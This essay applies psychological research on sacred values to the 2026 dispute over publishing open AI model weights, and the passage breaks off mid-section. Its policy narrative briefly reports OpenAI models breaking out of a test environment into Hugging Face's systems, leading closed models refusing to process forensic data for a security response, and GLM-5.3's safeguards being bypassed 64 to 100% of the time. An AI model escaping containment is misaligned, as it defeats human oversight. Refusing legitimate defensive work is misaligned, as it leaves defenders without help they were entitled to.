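# Sacred values and negotiating with principled advocates of open-weight AI

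## What is being negotiated when open weights are at stake?

Open weights are the trained parameters of an AI model, which its developer has published so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Governments, companies and campaigners disagree about whether developers should be free to publish the weights of the most capable models, and in 2026 this became an open political dispute in the United States. Some defenders of open weights have businesses that depend on them, while others treat openness as a moral commitment. Psychologists call something a person refuses to trade for material benefit a "sacred value", and they have studied what happens when one side of a negotiation holds such a value and the other tries to bargain in the usual way. Most of that research concerns political and religious conflicts. It is uncertain how well it applies to a dispute among software developers,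 but the question matters to anyone who wants the principled defenders of open weights to accept limits.

### What weights are, and why nobody can recall them

An AI model is mostly a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful outputs, and they then determine how it responds to users. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) defines weights as these numerical parameters. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that set off much of the 2026 dispute, has 2.8 trillion weights, and its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*.

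A model is closed when its developer keeps the weights private. Customers reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface, and every request passes through the developer's computers, which gives the developer a good deal of control. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, screens requests for signs of hacking or weapons work and can shut down a user's account, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

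Publishing the weights gives that control away. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James writes that users can run the model locally and pay only for electricity and hardware, hire any company to host it, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data. The largest models need specialized machines, though some small ones fit on a personal device. Researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to fine-tune away a safe open model's safeguards so that it complies with harmful requests.

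The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires more than open weights. A model must also come with its training code and either its training data or a detailed description of that data, so that outsiders can study how the model was made as well as run it.

A release is permanent because each download is a complete copy. The developer can take down the original page, but it cannot remove copies from other people's machines, and it often doesn't know who has them or what they have done to them. Neither side disputed this in 2026. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter that companies signed in defence of open weights and that Microsoft hosts, concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". By contrast, US export controls forced Anthropic to take its closed Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in the summer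 of 2026, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* recounts. No government could have withdrawn a model this way once its weights were on thousands of hard drives.

Because released weights cannot be recalled, the parties must reach any agreement about them before the release. After that, they can bargain only about the next model or about how people use the released one.

### The kinds of release restriction

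A release restriction is any rule or agreement that forbids, delays or sets conditions on publishing a model's weights. There are five main kinds:

- Bans: a government forbids developers to publish the weights of some or all models.
- Licensing: a developer needs official permission before it publishes.
- Testing before release: the developer or an outside body checks the model for dangerous abilities first, and the results may decide whether the weights come out.
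- Delay: the developer holds the weights back for a time, for instance while defenders fix the security flaws the model can find.
- Limits on use: the developer publishes the weights under terms that rule out some uses or attach conditions to them.

In this debate, "ban" can mean a restriction on using a model or a restriction on releasing its weights. American officials who talked of banning Chinese models in 2026 mostly meant stopping American companies from using them. That would not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, but defenders of open weights fought it as if it were a release restriction.

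A principled advocate may object more to limits on use than to a delay, even though a delay can seem the more serious restriction. A delay still ends with the weights in public. A licence that forbids some uses directly conflicts with the Open Source Initiative's position that everyone should be able to use, study, modify and share software without asking permission.

### The dispute of 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, recommended monitoring the evidence on open weights but not restricting them for the time being. Two years later the models were much stronger, and most of the capable open ones were Chinese.

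On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for the most capable ones, called "covered frontier models". Developers who joined would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says expressly that it creates no authority for mandatory licensing of new models, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the result as a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework. The review seems not to cover open weights, according to an August report on the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch, whose headline called the dividing line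 strange (*オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026)).

On July 16 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which topped one public leaderboard and came close to the best American closed models on several tests. Shares in American AI companies fell. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face said it had used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because the leading American closed models would not process the forensic data. Defenders of open weights repeated that story all week.

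The threats against Chinese developers followed on July 22. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of having "distilled" Anthropic's Fable model by training K3 on its outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said such conduct could lead to sanctions or placement on the Entity List, which subjects foreign organizations to American export controls. Moonshot had denied distilling other companies' models the day before, and several researchers doubted that it had enough time between Fable's launch and K3's completion to copy on the alleged scale. The same day, nearly 200 startups wrote to Trump asking the administration not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

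On July 24 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to share the industry letter. The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" because, they said, open weights spread access, competition and control. James (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the 25 original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google, which do, joined over the weekend. ComplexDiscovery found 77 names on the letter by July 28. Willison (2026) put the total at 235 on August 2 in *Open letters about AI development*, by which time Amazon had also signed. A later version has about 270 names.

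Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never sought a ban, and asked instead for safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Moonshot published K3's weights the same day. The licence lets anyone download, host and fine-tune the model, but large consumer products must credit it, and companies with high revenue from reselling access need a separate agreement. Moonshot had therefore already imposed one of the five kinds of restriction on the model at the centre of the dispute, apparently for commercial reasons.

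The argument changed in August, when a Chinese developer became worried about its own model. Z.ai (Zhipu AI) announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners got access in the meantime. Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in use. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, both sides could cite the episode as support, since the developer had shown restraint but still released the weights.

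On September 29, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, much as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In the researchers' simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never got past those of the protected Claude models. The two companies' models were close in raw ability to build exploits. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview.

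Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, replied on October 6 that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, and that this weakened the case for banning open models. The argument has some merit, since predictions of harm should be checked against events. But a month is a short time, and attackers do not usually announce which model they used. Anthropic's tests are better evidence of what the model can do than Lambert's observation is of what people have done with it. Anthropic also sells a competing closed model, as its critics quickly pointed out.

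The threats of July came to less than many had feared. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that no Chinese open-weight developer had been put on the Entity List over distillation, and that the American response consisted of technical defences, procurement bans and support for domestic rivals. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) reported that Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12, though an essay published in the *Journal of Democracy* later that month refers to his return. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the rules on selling AI chips to data centres abroad, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). This change affects who can train and run large models, but doesn't restrict the publication of weights.

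An American agreement could not control much of the supply of open-weight models. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for openness as well as security and control, and that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open models match the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

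### Sacred values and commercial interests

A sacred value is a value its holder refuses to trade for material benefit. Some researchers call it a protected value, and it need not be religious. For example, many people who care little about politics, and who skip an election because it is raining, would still be offended if a neighbour offered them $500 to vote a certain way, because they think votes should not be sold at any price. A homeowner who loves their house and will not leave for less than double the market price has a strong attachment but not a sacred value, because they would sell for enough money.

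Here, a principled advocate is someone who supports open weights as a moral commitment and not only for profit. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, is a plausible example. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes a dissident who cannot safely plan a protest using ChatGPT or Claude because the company could read the plans and a government could then demand them. Running a model on the dissident's own laptop avoids this. The Open Source Initiative bases its argument on the freedoms of software users. Neither argument is about revenue, but a person can argue from principle and still be willing to trade, so the argument alone does not show that the value is sacred.

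Many of the July signatories have more ordinary reasons. Nvidia sells the hardware people use to run downloaded models. Meta and Mistral publish open weights as part of their business, and the venture capital firms on the list fund startups that find the closed models too expensive. These interests don't make the signatories' arguments wrong, but they do mean that their position could change if their circumstances did.

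A negotiator therefore needs to know whether a supporter's reasons are commercial or moral. Material benefits can win over a commercial supporter. The signatories asked Washington for more computing power for startups and for shared datasets, and a government could offer both in return for, say, testing before release. A company would accept if the deal left it better off. The same offer perhaps cannot win over someone who supports open weights on moral grounds. It would do nothing for Gladstein, since cheaper computing for a startup in California does not make his dissident any safer.

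The two kinds of supporter also have different things to offer. A company such as Meta can agree to withhold its own weights. Gladstein and the Open Source Initiative have no frontier model to withhold, but they can offer their consent by ending their campaigns against a rule, helping draft it, or persuading the people who host and adapt open models that it is fair. Their consent matters a lot when one person sharing a copy is enough to defeat a restriction.

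It is hard for outsiders to tell principles from interests. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, both with roots in the free software movement, signed the same statement about shared knowledge and broad prosperity as Palantir and Coinbase. Companies have every reason to present an interest as a principle, since they lose nothing by it and seem harder to buy off than they are. Negotiators who believe them will give up too early on a deal that money could have closed, but if they assume that everybody is bluffing, they will eventually offer money to somebody who sincerely holds the principle.

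## What makes a value sacred, and how absolute is it?

Anyone can say that a principle is not for sale, so psychologists have looked for other signs that a person means it. Two groups began this work in the 1990s. Jonathan Baron and his colleagues, who write about "protected values", mostly asked people which actions they would refuse to accept at any price. Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, who write about "sacred values", studied how people judge someone who weighs such a value against money. The two groups describe much the same kind of person. But people abandoned many of their refusals when researchers pressed them to think of exceptions, offered them cash, or left them with no better option.

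### The marks of a sacred value

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) start from people's refusal to trade a value away. In studies like theirs, an absolutist is someone who says that no benefit, however great, would justify giving up the value.

Baron and Spranca think such values come from rules about actions rather than from concern about outcomes. A person who wants as much forest as possible to survive should agree to fell one wood to save ten. A person whose rule is "do not destroy forests" may refuse, because they would be doing the destroying. From this idea Baron and Spranca derived five more properties that protected values should have:

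- Quantity matters little. Breaking the rule once is about as bad as breaking it many times.
- The duty is tied to the agent. People care about their own part in an act, and not only about what comes of it.
- The rule is a moral obligation, which binds people whether they accept it or not.
- The thought of making the trade causes anger.
- People deny that a trade-off exists. They persuade themselves, for instance, that the forest can stay and nobody need lose a job.

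In five studies, people who refused to trade a value also tended to show these properties. The pattern held even when the experimenters couldn't tell which value participants had in mind, so it can't come entirely from a wish to look committed.

The questions are simple enough to use outside a laboratory. In 1996 Lim and Baron used a set of them to ask students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States about 20 actions, such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. For each action, students could answer that they did not oppose it, that they would allow it only for a great enough benefit, or that they would not allow it under any circumstances. The last answer marked a protected value. The students then agreed or disagreed with a series of statements about the action, which are shortened here.

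| Property | Statement | Opposed, but would trade | Would never trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | It is worse if twice as many people do this | 50% agree | 36% agree |
| Duty tied to the agent | It is wrong to invest in a company or government that does this | 51% | 84% |
| Moral obligation | This would be wrong even where everyone approved of it | 62% | 87% |
| Moral obligation | People have a duty to try to stop this, whether or not they think so | 58% | 83% |
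| Denial | People who call this necessary are serving their own interests | 60% | 85% |
| Anger | Thinking about this makes me angry (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.25 | 4.29 |

Anger and suspicion of the other side are useful signs of a sacred value because neither simply increases with opposition. Students who opposed an action but would have accepted a trade-off were no angrier than students who did not oppose it, and no more likely to think its defenders selfish. Both reactions were stronger only among the absolutists, who would not trade. In the dispute over open weights, each camp accuses the other of commercial motives. The accusation may be correct, but an absolutist would probably make it even against an opponent with nothing to gain.

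The evidence that absolutists ignore quantity is weaker. A third of those in the table still thought that twice as much was worse. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found only a weak tendency to ignore the number of acts. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* reproduced the effect with one way of asking about preferences, but given the overall results, its authors doubted that the effect is a basic property of these values.

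Researchers also disagree about whether sacred values mostly forbid actions or mostly require them. In three experiments, Ritov and Baron found that people with protected values were especially unwilling to cause a harm, compared with letting a similar harm happen. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reported the opposite for environmental choices, where the values came with a felt duty to act. People who held them strongly were also unaffected by changes of wording that swayed everyone else. *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* later replicated the original finding and argued that absolute duties to act must be rare, since they could make endless demands on a person. Perhaps the answer depends on the value. Openness could take either form, which would matter in a negotiation. Someone whose rule is "never help to lock up software" can accept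 a developer quietly keeping a model private, but someone whose rule is "publish" cannot.

The duty tied to the agent is the most awkward of these properties for anyone bargaining over open weights. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, describe people who say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change nothing. If openness is sacred to the principled advocates, they will guard their consent. They might refuse to endorse a release restriction that is certain to come into force anyway, but put up with the same restriction if nobody asked them to sign it.

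### Taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs

Baron's questions identify people who refuse to trade, but they don't explain why the offer of a trade would insult anyone. The difficulty of comparing unlike things doesn't seem to be the reason, since shoppers do it regularly without taking offence. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, argue that people organize their relationships using four models. In communal sharing, everyone in a group can use something and nobody keeps track of individual shares, as with clean air or a national park. Authority ranking puts people in order, giving some priority over others. Equality matching gives everyone the same amount, such as one vote each. Market pricing lets people exchange different things at a rate.

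Trades within a single relational model are usually easy. People take offence when somebody applies the wrong model, and they usually react worst when somebody puts a price on something that belongs to communal sharing. Fiske and Tetlock call such an exchange a taboo trade-off. Even considering one can do damage. For example, a parent who tries to work out a fair price for their child has already failed as a parent, whether or not they sell.

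If Fiske and Tetlock's theory is right, taboo trade-offs are likely in free software, because its users share code without tracking who owes what. But free software developers also sell their labour, many of them to large companies, so they are used to switching between relational models. The theory doesn't settle which relational model a given developer will apply to AI weights that cost a company millions of dollars to train. Cultures supply the rules for that choice, and people argue about those rules most when they apply to something new.

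*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) compared taboo trade-offs with two other kinds. A routine trade-off is between two ordinary goods, such as money and a clean house. A tragic trade-off is between two sacred values, such as the lives of two patients when a hospital can save only one.

Whether a trade is routine or taboo depends on who is judging. In their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups and selected those with consistent views: 34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 socialists and 12 libertarians. The students judged five ordinary purchases, including a house and a lawyer's services, and nine sales that the researchers classed as illegal in the United States, including votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 4.48 for the illegal sales and 2.68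 for the ordinary purchases, but the libertarians were hardly annoyed by any of the trades.

The libertarians' written comments suggest that they saved their outrage for "moral busy bodies" who keep inventing injuries to third parties to justify new regulation. Twelve students is a small sample, but the finding matters because some resistance to release restrictions is resistance to regulation in general. An open-weights advocate with libertarian views might not mind being offered money, but could be much more offended if someone defended a licensing rule by claiming that open models endanger the public.

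### The hospital administrator

The best-known test of these ideas is the second experiment in the same paper. Tetlock and colleagues gave 228 people a short story about Robert, who manages health care at a large hospital and must decide how to use its resources. The story had eight versions.

In half of the scenarios, Robert faced a tragic trade-off, with one liver for two dying boys, five-year-old Johnny and a six-year-old. In the other half, he faced a taboo trade-off between saving Johnny and spending the $1,000,000 that the transplant would cost on other needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors. The scenarios also varied in whether Robert found the choice easy and made it quickly or found it very difficult and made it only after long thought, and in whether he saved Johnny or took the alternative.

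The readers rated how foolish, immoral and disgusting the decision was, among other things, on seven-point scales, and the researchers combined the ratings into an outrage score. When Robert had to choose between two boys' lives, the score was almost the same whether he saved Johnny (3.72) or the other boy (3.81). When he had to choose between saving Johnny and spending the money on the hospital, the score was much higher if he chose the hospital (5.41) than if he saved Johnny (2.45).

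The time he took also mattered, but in opposite directions.

| Average outrage (1 to 7) | Quick, easy decision | Slow, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: Johnny or the money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Tragic: Johnny or another boy | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Readers respected Robert for agonizing over a choice between two children, but held it against him when he agonized over a choice between a child and a million dollars. They judged him least harshly (1.51) when he chose Johnny over the money at once, and most harshly (5.71) when he thought for a long time and then kept the money. In that last case, they were also most inclined to dismiss him, punish him and end their friendship with him. Saving Johnny after long thought earned him less approval than saving Johnny immediately.

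One weakness of the story is that a million dollars' worth of equipment and doctors would presumably save other patients, so Robert's "taboo" choice was partly a choice between lives that the researchers described in terms of money. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as routine or tragic. The participants were also judging a stranger in a questionnaire, which required no sacrifice from them.

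Later researchers seem to have tested related ideas more often than they have repeated the experiment. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner ran two experiments with all three kinds of trade-off and found that how hard a choice felt followed a different pattern from how bad it felt. They argue that a sacred value can make a decision easier because it rules out one of the options before people weigh them. This is consistent with the readers' view that Robert should have had nothing to think about if he really held Johnny's life sacred.

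A negotiation is a long deliberation, often in front of an audience. If the result also holds for negotiations, a campaigner who spends three months discussing what the government might offer in return for their support could lose standing with other campaigners, even if they turn the offer down. Talks about how to reconcile openness with another serious moral aim should do less harm to their reputation, and might improve it.

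### Outrage, cleansing and giving way

Tetlock and colleagues explain these reactions with the sacred-value-protection model, in which people defend a threatened sacred value in two main ways. The first is moral outrage, which includes thinking badly of the offender, feeling anger or contempt, and wanting to punish them. The outrage also extends to anyone who fails to join in the punishment, which gives community members a reason to condemn an unacceptable deal even if they privately don't mind it much.

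The other defence is moral cleansing. According to the model, a person who merely considers a taboo trade-off feels tainted and looks for a way to reaffirm the value. In the experiment with political groups, the researchers asked students to volunteer against a fictitious proposal to legalize the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives who had already read the list of taboo sales rated their willingness at 5.68 and 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.35 and 4.48 for those who got the request before the list. In the hospital experiment, readers of the money story were more willing to help an organ donation campaign than readers of the story about two boys (4.88 against 4.06).

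Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation. Students who had just read about people buying and selling children may have decided that the proposal was a real threat, and readers of the hospital story may have concluded that the city needed more donated organs. Under either explanation, an offensive proposal can leave people more willing to act for their cause than they were before. However, the researchers measured only what people said they would do.

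The same researchers never thought that people live up to all this. They treat sacredness as something a community declares, and they note that its members' choices may contradict the declaration. For example, no hospital can spend a million dollars on every patient. Fiske and Tetlock describe how officials cope when they have to make such choices. They keep the different spheres of life separate, hide the trade-off in vague language, pass the decision to someone else, or put it off. Frankly explaining what they are giving up, and for what, is probably the least effective tactic politically.

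*Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) goes further. It argues that most of the research had used low stakes, and that deference to sacred values must decline as the stakes rise because people can't give unlimited resources to every cause. This is an argument from scarcity, not an experimental result. It is surely right about public budgets, but it applies less obviously to open weights, because refusing to endorse a restriction costs an advocate very little money. Any harm from the refusal would occur only if the warnings about dangerous models turn out to be correct, and most of it would fall on other people.

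### What happens when people look for exceptions

Baron and Leshner suspected that many absolute statements are careless, and that people agree nothing could justify destroying a rainforest because they haven't tried to think of anything that could, such as a cure for malaria. So the researchers asked people to think of exceptions.

In the first of seven experiments, Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, including building a dam that threatens fish with extinction and electing a politician who has made racist comments. The students called an action unacceptable, whatever the benefits, 57% of the time. The rate ranged from 28% for eating tuna when the boats kill dolphins to 90% for a company that dumps its trash in a river. Leshner then told the students that some of these might not really be protected values and asked them to name benefits that would make each action acceptable.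 They could think of one for about half of their absolute answers, but they changed only 10% of those answers.

The later experiments had similar results. In one, people who thought of an exception gave up the absolute answer 40% of the time, compared with 5% for those who could not. But the overall share of absolute answers only fell from 57% to 54%. In another, absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on the questions where the researchers had asked for exceptions. The rate on the other questions did not change, so people who had admitted one exception did not go on to look for others.

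The kinds of exception matter more to a negotiator than their number. In the experiment that recorded them, 20 of the exceptions to absolute answers were trades in kind, such as sacrificing some lives to save more lives, or one species to save several. Only nine were trades for something different. Baron and Leshner point out that participants had just answered questions about trades in kind, which may have suggested the idea to them. Still, the result suggests that an advocate who would never exchange openness for money might accept a limited restriction that protected openness elsewhere.

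Baron and Leshner also asked 52 people to imagine being a president choosing between cuts to two programmes, such as famine relief and protecting endangered species. In about two-thirds of the cases where participants held both as protected values, they did not think it immoral to cut either one. They were also more likely to say that such choices can always be avoided (23% of cases, against 12% for ordinary values), which looks like the denial that Baron and Spranca predicted.

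Refusals also weakened when the risk of harm was small. In an experiment about genetically engineered wheat, some participants said they would accept it only if it did no harm at all. Yet they approved it 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. Approval fell to 7.5% when the chance of harm was one in ten. A final experiment varied both the number of harmful events and their probability, and absolutists responded to both about as much as other people did, which is evidence against the idea that quantity doesn't matter to them.

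If open-weights advocates are like these participants, a rule that would block one release in a thousand should meet much less resistance than a general licensing requirement. But in about a quarter of the cases in the wheat experiment, participants agreed that allowing it could lead down a slippery slope. A person who thinks that way about software will see a small restriction as a step toward larger ones.

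Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". Their results only partly support this, since most absolute answers survived the challenge. The method also tended to encourage concessions, because the interviewer told participants that some of their answers might be mistaken and asked them to reconsider. The participants were mainly students who were paid a few dollars to answer questions about dolphins and lead pipes, and probably few had spent years campaigning on those subjects.

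The way researchers present a choice can also change people's answers. Bartels (2008) found that people's moral rules affected their approval of a harmful decision when they judged it alone. When they compared it with the alternative, the total harm mattered, and whether somebody had caused or allowed the harm no longer did. Someone who rejects a testing rule in the abstract might therefore judge it less harshly when comparing it with a realistic alternative.

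### Real money for a signature

People can say they could imagine an exception without giving anything up. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) tried to make the choice more real by paying people to sign statements that contradicted their own beliefs.

The 43 adults in the experiment first chose between 62 pairs of opposing statements. Some were trivial, such as being a Coke drinker or a Pepsi drinker, while others concerned belief in God or willingness to kill an innocent person. The researchers then held an auction in which participants could sell any of their answers. For each answer, they named the lowest price they would take, from $1 to $100, or declined to sell. They then rolled dice for a number up to 100, and if the roll beat their price, they sold the answer for that many dollars. Participants had reason to be honest, because naming a higher price than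 they really wanted could only lose them a sale they would have liked. At the end, they signed a sheet listing their beliefs, with the opposite statement in place of each one they had sold.

On average, participants put 58.6% of their answers up for sale, though one person offered only 8% and at least one offered everything. Most answers either sold for the minimum of $1 or were not for sale, and higher prices became less common towards $100. Participants were also more willing to sell their answers for real money than they had been when asked hypothetically whether they would take money to change the corresponding behaviour. The statements they most often refused to sell concerned the sanctity of human life, especially children's lives.

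The refusals seem stable over time. When the researchers asked again 6 to 14 months later, participants gave the same answer on 96.4% of the items they had refused to sell, a higher rate than for the items they had been willing to sell. Participants said they had decided based on right and wrong for 73.2% of the items they refused to sell and 27.8% of the others.

Thirty-two of the participants had read the statements in a brain scanner before they knew about the auction. Statements they later refused to sell produced more activity in two regions that earlier studies had linked to moral judgement and retrieving rules. Berns and colleagues take this as evidence that people retrieve sacred values as rules instead of calculating their worth. That fits Baron and Spranca's theory, but scans show only indirectly how someone reasons, since the same region can take part in many tasks.

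The auction is weaker evidence about high prices than it seems. Participants received the average over all their items rather than the full sum for every sale, so with 62 items each additional sale added less than a dollar, on average, to their expected payment. Somebody who won't disown God for a dollar might still do it for a million, although Berns and colleagues argue from the falling number of bids near $100 that a higher limit would have made little difference. Signing a sheet of paper also committed nobody to anything, which made selling a belief easier and less meaningful.

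Two of the co-authors, Jeremy Ginges and Scott Atran, had previously studied sacred values in violent political conflicts. They and their colleagues accept that experimenters cannot produce the real consequences of a sacred choice, or ethically put volunteers in situations that would test one, so they used a signed sheet instead. This limitation gives them a reasonable answer to anyone who concludes from laboratory studies that all sacred values have a price. The beliefs people sign away for small sums in front of a researcher may be weaker than the ones they defend in a real dispute, alongside others who share them.

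Research on committed militants partly supports this answer. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* found that supporters of an Al Qaeda associate rated their willingness to fight and die at 6.61 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for other values. They also answered faster when the value was sacred, and the same values were still sacred to them six months later. But *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* notes that researchers chose participants in such studies for their extreme views, which limits how far the results apply to anyone else. Open-source campaigners are presumably much more like the volunteers in the auction than the militants, though they are far more invested in their cause than a student is in what happens to dolphins.

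### Pseudo-sacred values in negotiation

Researchers who study negotiation have generally been more suspicious of sacred values. In a 1998 textbook passage quoted at length in Gibson's *Making Sense of the Sacred* (2011), Leigh Thompson wrote that truly sacred values cannot exist because everyone has their price. She added that calling an issue sacred may be a ploy, since it excludes the issue from bargaining and improves the negotiator's chances of a good settlement. Her warning about ploys is sensible, but her claim about prices rests on the definition of a utility function. That definition assumes the point in dispute, which is whether, for real people, enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another.

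A more useful idea from the same group is the pseudo-sacred value, which its holder declares non-negotiable but will trade under some conditions. *Conflict Management*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, notes that people may waver like this without realizing it, so calling such a value non-negotiable need not be a lie. The negotiator's alternatives if the talks fail matter most. Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009), in *The reality and myth of sacred issues in ideologically-based negotiations*, found that sacred issues had no effect on the outcome when negotiators believed their alternatives were weak. They suggest that whether people stand on principle may depend on whether they have a good alternative to a deal.

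Gibson describes a test, devised by Max Bazerman, Ann Tenbrunsel and Kimberly Wade-Benzoni, for whether a value is truly sacred. Such a value should have the same effect on a negotiation whether the alternatives to a deal are good or bad. If people give way as soon as an impasse looks likely to hurt them, the value was only pseudo-sacred. The researchers' example is a Maya community in Mexico that faced logging in its sacred forest. The community believed that felling the trees would make stars fall from the sky, but it agreed to selective felling because that deal would keep as many stars in the sky as possible.

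Gibson objects to drawing this conclusion from people who had so little power. In his view, the Maya still believed in the stars and were trying to lose as few as they could. He makes the same point about the Anangu, the Aboriginal owners of Uluru in central Australia. They leased the rock to a government conservation agency for 99 years on the condition that tourists could climb it, though they regarded the climb as a desecration throughout. The park permanently closed the climb in 2019, after decades of Anangu objections, which supports Gibson's reading. A party that yields under pressure may still hold the value and return to it when the balance of power changes.

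Gibson's objection is strong, and it makes the test less decisive than its inventors hoped. If people hold firm when doing so requires a large sacrifice, that is good evidence of a sacred value, but giving way doesn't prove they were bluffing, because they may have had no choice.

Defenders of open weights are in a better position than the Maya were. If talks fail, American and Chinese developers can go on publishing weights. Based on Tenbrunsel and colleagues' findings, sacred claims should have the most effect in this situation, because the people making them can do without a deal. A government close to passing a binding law would get more concessions, but it would not know whether it had uncovered a bluff or forced sincere opponents into a deal they intended to undo.

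### Telling conviction from a bargaining posture

Nobody has tested a method for telling sacred values from bargaining positions on software developers, but the experiments suggest that one sign is how a person responds to a better offer. Somebody who is holding out for more should move closer to agreement, while somebody with a sacred value should not move and may become angrier. *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*, in Scientific American, describes a study in which people who considered Iran's nuclear programme sacred showed less support for a deal when it included money. Making an offer as a test will offend a sincere person, so it is safer to find out how they have responded to other people's offers.

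Posturing also requires an audience, so an advocate who says the same thing in private, to people with no influence over the outcome, probably believes it. Exaggeration alone doesn't prove bad faith, though, because people who sincerely believe that something is wrong may feel free to exaggerate how wrong it is. In Lim and Baron's survey, absolutists said about half the time that it was all right to overstate one's opposition in public, only slightly more often than other students.

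A negotiator can also ask what would justify an exception. A person with a pseudo-sacred value is likely to mention something they want for themselves, such as funding or computing power. Absolutists in Baron and Leshner's experiments often could not think of anything, and when they could, they usually named a benefit to the same value. An advocate who says they would accept a delay if it guaranteed the weights' later release is giving this kind of answer, which is worth writing down because an agreement could start from it.

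How long someone has held a value also helps show whether they are sincere, given how stable the unsold beliefs were in the auction experiment. Someone who defended open software for 15 years before it had any commercial value to them is more credible than a company that adopted the principle in the week its competitors came under threat. Conduct is better evidence than speeches, but mainly when it involved some sacrifice. Baron and Leshner warn that people often break rules they sincerely hold, and feel guilty about it. So turning down a well-paid job at a closed AI company is good evidence of a developer's conviction, but using ChatGPT every day is hardly any evidence against it.

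## Does offering payment make people refuse harder?

Psychologists who study sacred values have found cases where adding a material benefit to a deal increases opposition to it, when it should normally reduce opposition or make no difference. They call this a backfire effect. The best evidence comes from people living through a violent conflict, and even there, money reduced opposition among participants who were not absolutists. Whether to offer money therefore depends on how many absolutists are in the group and how much harm their anger could do.

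### Peace deals in the West Bank and Gaza

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, described possible peace deals to people whose lives the deals would change. Earlier experiments on sacred values had mostly asked American students about imaginary dilemmas. Ginges and colleagues surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, many of whom would have to leave their homes to make room for a Palestinian state. They also surveyed 535 Palestinian refugees, who claim a right to return to their former homes inside Israel, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

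All the participants opposed the compromises in the deals. The researchers classed participants as absolutists if they said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify giving way. Among the settlers, 46% said that the Jewish people could never give up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% treated both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return as sacred. About 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

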